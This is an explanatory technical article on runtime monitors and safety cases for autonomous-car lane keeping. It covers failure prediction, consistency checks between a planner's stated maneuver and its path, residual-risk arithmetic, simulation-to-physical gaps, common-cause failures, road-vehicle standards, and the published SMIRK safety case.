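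The forecast also needs an accurate measurement of the car's offset at runtime. A simulator provides this directly, but a real car would need either precise positioning and a map or a separate lane detector that still works in fog.

### Learning from disengagements

Crashes are expensive training examples, but an automated car also fails in a milder way when it can't continue and a human has to take over. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained classifiers on recordings of such disengagements to predict new ones up to seven seconds ahead. The average accuracy depended on the input:

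| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, accelerations and turning rate | 78.8% |
| Recent planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Unlike in Advani's audit, the combination here outperformed each input used alone. The three classifiers were trained separately, and Kuhn then merged their predictions, so no single network had to process all the inputs at once.

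The combined classifier predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15%. Seven seconds would give an attentive driver plenty of time, but if the classifier judged each ten-second stretch of safe driving once, a 15% false positive rate would mean 54 false alarms an hour. A disengagement also differs from a lane departure. It may happen because of an obstacle the car can't get past. If a steering network lets the car drift off the road and no component reports a fault, there may never be a disengagement.

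### Comparing the plan with the planner's stated reasons

Some of the newest planners describe the intended maneuver in text before planning a path. NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 generates a short statement such as "keep lane" and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* tests whether a monitor can detect failures by comparing the two. A mismatch, such as a "keep lane" statement followed by a path that leaves the lane, indicates an error.

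The stated intention could help a monitor tell an intended lane crossing from a drift, which geometric rules do badly. This works only if the stated intention makes sense, and in 50 of 150 examples it did not, usually because the text referred to something that was not in the scene. Statements about lane keeping were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but statements about lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The monitor would therefore be least dependable during intended lane changes, which are the crossings it needs to recognise.

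The study then had language models and a decision model judge whether the path matched the text in the 100 examples with reliable text. Given only plain coordinates, these judges made mistakes on bends. In one case, the text described a small move to the left, while the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. But relative to the lane, the car had moved left, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of it. When the judges also received positions relative to the lane from a detailed map, their F1 scores rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

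Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the map-based monitor flagged seven of them with every judge. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths. One version of SelfOracle, adapted to the same camera images, flagged three of the unsafe paths, and another flagged none. The two unsafe paths that the map-based monitor missed matched their text, so even a perfect consistency check would not have flagged them.

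Two of the three judges with measured times were too slow for driving, with typical delays of 3.75 and 30.5 seconds. The decision model, which returns probabilities without writing text, took 0.10 seconds but had the lowest F1 score of the four judges, at 0.65. The monitor ran only on recorded plans, so its alarms never changed how the car drove. If a car has a map detailed enough for this check, a simpler monitor could compare the planned path with the lane directly and use the text only to decide whether a crossing was intended.

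### Failures missing from the training data

Learned monitors need examples of failures to train on, and good driving networks rarely fail. If a car leaves its lane once in ten hours, collecting 1,000 departures takes 10,000 hours of driving. Xiong and colleagues counted a path within a metre of another road user as a failure, and still only about 8% of their frames were failures. A model can be right on about 92% of these frames by never raising an alarm. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues divided the safe frames into several groups, combined each group with all the failures, trained one model on each combination and averaged the models' predictions.

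Simulation can produce failures faster, especially if it concentrates on moments when the car nearly failed. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, reruns the few seconds around each near miss after swapping the nearest road user's vehicle for another model or changing its steering. With ten-second clips and the planner InterFuser, it exposed 94 collisions. An exhaustive search that tried every second of every drive found 233 but took about 43 days of computing. A version for lane keeping could start from moments when the car came close to the edge of its lane and vary the light, the road surface or the car's heading.

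Such methods only vary scenes that developers already have. They do not produce kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which a monitor trained on labelled failures may not detect. Liang and colleagues tested the probe on new routes, but the failures there belonged to categories it had been trained on. A stricter test would leave one category, such as collisions with fixed objects, out of training and measure how many of those failures the probe still catches.

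A monitor trained on past failures can become outdated when the driving network improves. Suppose testing shows that the network often leaves the road at bends in low sun, and developers retrain it until it no longer does. The monitor's training data now describe failures that have stopped happening and include no examples of those that remain. Retraining can also change what the network's internal variables represent, so a probe that reads them may need new weights after every update. A monitor that uses speed, offset and the planned path has an advantage because those quantities mean the same thing after retraining.

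Novelty-based monitors have nearly the opposite strengths, but they are poor at predicting which familiar-looking scenes are dangerous. In Advani's audit, the novelty of VAD's camera features predicted large planning errors or collisions with an AUROC of 0.500, which is exactly chance, and the novelty of its overhead view of the scene reached only 0.526. The test drives came from the same dataset as the training drives, so few scenes were unfamiliar. Novelty worked better for LaneSegNet, the network that maps lanes, predicting poor lane geometry with an AUROC of 0.729.

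Using both kinds of monitor catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. If each raises a false alarm on 5% of safe frames, independently of the other, nearly 10% of safe frames will trigger at least one. The car can limit the harm by responding differently to each monitor. It could slow down in an unfamiliar scene, because the failure predictor may be unreliable there. A high predicted risk in a familiar scene, where the predictor has relevant training data, would justify handing the steering to a backup controller immediately.

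## What a monitor can support in a safety case

In a safety case, developers argue that a system is safe enough by linking claims about it to measured evidence. High recall in a test is not enough by itself to show that a car is safe enough. For example, developers might claim that after a timely alarm, the backup controller keeps the car in its lane. Their evidence might be 500 simulated takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If all 500 takeovers happened on dry roads, the developers must explain why the result also holds in rain, or limit the claim to dry roads.

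*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for pairing a machine-learning component with a monitor. The developers make one claim about the component, another that the monitor detects when the system is about to leave its safe operating region, and a third that a recovery action brings it back. They must also justify why the three parts together make the system safe. This last step is the difficult one because the combination can fail even when each part passes its own tests.

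### A sample argument for lane keeping

Suppose developers want to claim that, within its operational design domain, a car unintentionally leaves its lane at most once in 10,000 hours, and that false alarms add no unacceptable risk. The figure is invented. The claim depends on six others:

| Subclaim | Evidence that would support it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for an out-of-bounds event covers the dangerous departures | A hazard analysis and a review of recorded near misses | The rule ignores drifting into an oncoming lane |
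| Alarms come early enough | Recall at the lead time the fallback needs, with a threshold fixed in advance | The test counts alarms that come too late to help |
| The fallback succeeds | Closed-loop tests in which the monitor's own alarms start the fallback | The backup loses the lane in the same fog as the network |
| False alarms are tolerable | False alarms per hour on long drives, and what happened after each one | The car brakes hard in front of other traffic |
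| The tests represent real driving | A comparison of test conditions with the operational design domain, and physical tests | Failures on the road have causes that the simulator lacks |
| The monitor is working | Self-tests and an analysis of hardware and software faults | The camera freezes on a familiar image |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. The frozen camera is easy to overlook. A monitor that keeps receiving the same sunny image will keep returning a low score, so it also needs to check that each image is new.

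Developers need to test the fallback to find out how much lead time it needs before they can decide which alarms count towards recall. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats deriving a monitor's requirements from safety objectives as one of the main design questions. Studies of lane departures have mostly started with a score instead and measured how much it can predict.

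### How much risk remains

If the network alone would leave the lane λ times per hour, the monitor gives a timely alarm for a share R of those events, and the fallback then succeeds with probability s, the remaining event rate is

λ(1 − R·s)

With R = 0.94 and s = 0.95, R·s is 0.893, so about 11% of events remain. A network that would leave its lane once in ten hours would then do so about once in 93 hours. R has to be the recall at the required lead time. The ensemble of 50 networks averaged 94% recall over three warning times but only 84% at three seconds, which would leave about 20% of events.

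Improving only one part of the system has limited benefit. Even a perfect monitor would leave 5% of departures if the fallback failed one time in 20. To get from one departure in ten hours to one in 10,000, R·s, the fraction of departures prevented, would have to reach 0.999. If the network improved to one departure in 1,000 hours, an R·s of 0.9 would be enough.

The formula assumes that the monitor is always running. If it is silently out of action 2% of the time, R·s falls from 0.893 to 0.875, and 12.5% of events remain.

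False alarms add a second term. If the monitor raises f false alarms per hour and each leads to an equally serious event with probability h, the total is

λ(1 − R·s) + f·h

For the network that leaves its lane once in ten hours, the monitor and fallback prevent 0.089 departures per hour. At 12 false alarms an hour, the monitor and fallback do more harm than good if more than one false alarm in 134 causes an event as serious as a lane departure.

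*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes three similar quantities. Safety Gain is the benefit of the monitor, Residual Hazard is the danger that remains, and Availability Cost is the performance lost by using it. To calculate them, developers must specify how each of the network's predictions affects future hazards and rewards. For lane keeping, they would have to decide how bad an unnecessary stop is compared with a departure, a choice that is implicit in the F3 score.

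### What test numbers permit

The 2024 comparison by Grewal and colleagues contained 265 failures. Suppose a monitor caught every one of them. If its true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)²⁶⁵. This falls to 5% when m is 1.1%, so a perfect result still allows a miss rate of about 1.1% at 95% confidence. Smaller and larger tests give these limits:

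| Independent failures, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 71 | 4.1% |
| 265 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The failures in these studies are not independent. The ThirdEye study recorded 349 failures in 71 drives, and about two-thirds came from only 20 drives with damaged networks. A damaged network that misses one bend will probably miss similar bends for the same reason. If failures within a drive were so alike that each drive counted as one observation, a monitor that caught every failure could still have a true miss rate of up to 4.1%. For damaged networks alone, the limit would be 14%.

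Testing a monitor on more failures of the same kind does not show how well it works in conditions missing from the test. Suppose 10% of real departures happen in low sun, the test includes none of these, and the monitor misses half of them. It then misses at least 5% of all departures on the road, however many failures it caught in fog and rain.

The same limits apply to the fallback. To support an R·s of 0.999, developers would need about 3,000 independent failures in a row in which the alarm came in time and the fallback kept the car in its lane. Most of the lane studies did not connect a fallback, so they provide no estimate of s.

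### From the simulator to a physical car

The argument also needs evidence that simulated failures resemble real ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested this with a 1:16-scale model car and a simulated copy of the car and its track. The physical track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h.

The researchers trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for the two settings. Each of the six networks first drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then corrupted the camera images during driving in 19 ways, such as blur, fog, noise and changed brightness, at five strengths. The study comprised 642 one-lap drives, including some under deliberate attacks on the network.

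The physical car did not report its position on the track, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it, using simulated images that another network had converted to look real. The trained network's estimates were off by an average of 2.3 cm, about 4% of the track's width.

In normal driving, steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the physical car, but the car's position on the track did. The physical car took a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, possibly because of noisier images or the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels. Someone who compared only steering angles would have wrongly concluded that the simulator reproduced the driving well.

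With corrupted images, the simulated and physical drives had equally severe outcomes in 58% of 285 pairs. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Under deliberate attacks, only the simulated car ever did worse. A simulator can therefore understate some dangers and overstate others, so no single correction factor would convert simulated failure rates into real ones.

The study also bears on white-box monitors, because it measured the networks' uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, so a threshold set in the simulator would probably raise more false alarms on the physical car. The ranking of drives by uncertainty carried over better than the uncertainty values. Of 86 corrupted settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, 25 made the physical car leave it. Stocco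 and colleagues selected the settings with high uncertainty in simulation. These included 21 of those 25, along with 21 others in which the physical car stayed on the track.

This was a test of which conditions to try on the physical car, and did not measure whether uncertainty rose a few seconds before a lane departure. Lead time may transfer poorly even if the ranking transfers well, because it depends on how quickly the car drifts and how soon the steering responds. Tests on a model car at walking pace also provide little evidence about tyres, suspension or motorway speeds. Ayerdi and colleagues later tested a monitor itself, the rule-checking MarMot, in the real world.

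A safety case could use simulation to find dangerous conditions and a smaller number of physical tests to check the results. Stocco and colleagues also suggest using several simulators with different weaknesses. Agreement between simulators would be reassuring, but they may all leave out the same physical effect.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Testing the network and the monitor separately seems to require far less driving than testing them together. Showing directly that a car leaves its lane at most once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a departure. Developers might instead drive 300 hours to show that the network alone fails at most once in 100 hours, and use 300 simulated failures to show that the monitor and fallback miss at most 1% of failures. Multiplying the two limits gives the same maximum of one departure in 10,000 hours. If each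 limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's miss rate applies to this network's failures in real use. It may not apply if the network and the monitor share a camera. If water on the lens hides a lane marking, the network may steer wrongly and the monitor may detect nothing unusual. Shared training data can have the same effect. If the recordings contain many images taken through a wet lens, the autoencoder may have learned to reconstruct them well even though the network never learned to steer with them.

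*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calculates that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, has a recall of 0.991. Suppose that half of each sensor's misses come from heavy rain that blinds all five at once. Each sensor still has a recall of 0.9, but the majority vote's recall falls to about 0.95, so it misses nearly six times as many objects as it would if the sensors failed independently. The template therefore calls for evidence that identifies possible common causes of failure and arguments for why they do not occur.

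Separate sensors remove only some of the dependence. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) paired an end-to-end driving network in CARLA with a monitor that contained no neural network and used its own lidar, a laser distance sensor. The monitor triggered emergency braking when an obstacle was too close. They saved the driving network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios.

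Each scenario first ran without the monitor. If the car crashed, the researchers replayed the same drive with braking enabled during the last two seconds and recorded whether the monitor prevented the crash. The share of crashes it prevented is its coverage, which corresponds to R·s. These are the results for the second and fifth versions of the network, averaged over four levels of traffic in the last column:

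| | Crashes per km without monitor, default traffic | Coverage, default traffic | Crashes per km with monitor, all traffic levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.154 |
| Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.174 |

The fifth version crashed less often than the second when driving alone, but more often when each was paired with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and the monitor missed a larger share of those that remained. Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the monitor's miss rate on the second version gave an estimate of 0.107 crashes per kilometre with the monitor, 39% below the true rate.

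The same could happen with lane departures. In this invented example, an image monitor leads to a successful takeover in 90% of departures in fog but only 10% of those at sunny bends with worn markings:

| Network | Departures in fog per 1,000 hours | Departures at worn markings | Prevented | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Retrained for fog | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
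| Retrained for fog, but worse at worn markings | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

In the last row, the network alone has half as many departures as before, but the car has more than before. At the original coverage of 74%, developers would have expected the car to have only 1.3 departures.

Terrosi and colleagues used a very immature driving network that crashed every few kilometres, and they present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size. In their setup, the monitor could also prevent crashes but not cause them. Even so, a safety case cannot assume that a coverage figure still applies after the network changes.

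Developers can give the monitor different information, for example from lidar, a map or a camera with a different view, or train it on data from other roads or another team. Both approaches can reduce the failures that the network and monitor share, but the lidar experiment shows why neither is enough. The most direct remedy is to run the current network, monitor and fallback together and count the remaining lane departures. Developers then have to repeat this test after every retraining, which takes up much of the effort that separate tests were meant to save.

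### What the standards and rules ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken processor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the system works as designed but isn't capable enough. If a steering network lets the car drift out of its lane without any fault, that hazard falls under ISO 21448. Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, change the system to reduce the risk, test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Adding a runtime monitor can be one of these changes to the system. The monitor's computer and wiring still have to meet ISO 26262.

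Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 specifies how much recall or lead time is enough. ISO 21448 sets high-level requirements and leaves each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including assurance arguments and safety measures during operation.

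UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It also calls for developers to track safety performance indicators, which show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For a lane monitor, a useful indicator would be the number of departures without a timely alarm per 1,000 hours. Developers learn from such indicators over weeks or months, so the indicators cannot help a car that is already drifting.

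*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and reusable argument patterns for machine-learning components. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it on data that had no influence on training, and testing it in the complete system. Because most of the monitors in the lane studies are neural networks, developers would have to complete these stages for the monitor as well as for the steering network.

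*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* keeps machine learning out of the monitor in its example. A learned monitor may be as hard to verify as the network it checks, and the safety argument relies on the monitor being more trustworthy than the network. Simple rules, such as a threshold on the time to lane crossing, are therefore preferable wherever they give enough warning. A learned monitor could still add an earlier, less trusted warning.

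The new UN rules on automated driving systems also centre on the safety case, but they are not yet fully in force. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under separate international agreements. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries in its agreement object, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

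Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting from vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore use a monitor as part of its argument but would itself have to justify the monitor's required recall.

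One requirement in the UN rules refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposed explanation that extends these words to any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operational design domain, including faults without a warning signal. That seems to cover silent drift, in which a network steers off the road while every component reports normal operation.

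*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, and the version in force was consolidated in March 2026. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the standard, a car that relies on a human to take over must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if that person does not respond.

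### SMIRK, a published example

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS and ISO 21448 to SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the whole safety case. SMIRK includes an autoencoder like SelfOracle's, but uses it to prevent braking. Radar first detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the autoencoder flags the object as unlike the training data, SMIRK does not brake, which is meant to avoid "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones.

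A separate team tested the system on 208,884 simulated images that had played no part in its development:

| Measure | Limit | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

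Without the autoencoder, SMIRK exceeded the limit on false detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement with the autoencoder. But within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 2,762 correct detections along with 307 false ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. The stated limits allowed this because the limit on missed pedestrians was much looser than the limit on false detections.

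The third row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the results table allows 3%. SMIRK with the autoencoder meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Publishing the full case lets outsiders find such problems.

The averages also hide a weakness in detecting men at close range. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets its limits when children are assessed separately. But all 2,762 lost detections were within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of men. If men and women appeared equally often at that distance, as they did in the data overall, SMIRK missed more than 8% of men there, above the 7% limit. A lane monitor's results need a similar breakdown by road shape, surface and light, because high average recall could hide a type of bend where the monitor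 nearly always fails.

SMIRK also shows that detecting a danger does not always prevent harm. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, it braked every time but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, leaving almost no time to slow down. In the formula above, R was 1 and s was 0.92.

SMIRK never braked for an object in the ghost-braking tests, but these covered only 13 scenarios and 13 slightly altered copies. Even 26 independent successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 11%. The objects were basic shapes such as cones and spheres, and the simulated scenes contained only what the developers had added. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the tests can show about objects on real roads, and they state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

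### Leaving the domain or leaving the lane

The SMIRK team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, and it showed promise at detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a single object changed its score too little, so the team switched to a small area around the object. The whole-image version could support a claim about the surroundings but not about the object ahead.

A lane monitor can be used to support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that the car has left its operational design domain, for example because visibility has fallen below 100 m. The stronger is that the car is about to leave its lane. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly separates guards that check the environment from guards that check the health of the learned component, and warns that a measure suited to one task may not suit the other.

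A monitor that supports only the weaker claim can still reduce risk. Developers measure a network's departure rate within its operational design domain, and that rate no longer applies once the car leaves the domain. Suppose the network leaves its lane once in 1,000 hours inside the domain and once an hour outside it, and the car spends 1% of its time outside. In 1,000 hours, it has about one departure inside the domain and ten outside. If a monitor detects 90% of the time spent outside and a fallback drives safely during that time, the departures outside fall from ten to one, and the total falls from about 11 to 2. The monitor does not reduce departures inside the domain.

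The evidence for the weaker claim is also easier to collect. Developers can drive across the domain's boundary in simulation and measure how soon the alarm comes, without waiting for the car to fail. An alarm in thick fog is correct if thick fog is outside the domain, even if the car would have stayed in its lane. Some boundaries may need only a simple sensor, such as a light sensor to detect darkness.

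An image-based monitor needs more justification because it measures how unusual an image looks, while developers define the domain by roads, weather and speed. The monitor may raise an alarm at a harmless change inside the domain, and it may miss a thin layer of ice that takes the car outside it. The developers would have to test for both errors at each boundary of the domain.

The stronger claim requires the stricter test, which compares the seconds before a departure with safe driving in the same fog. An alarm that stays on in both cases supports only the weaker claim.
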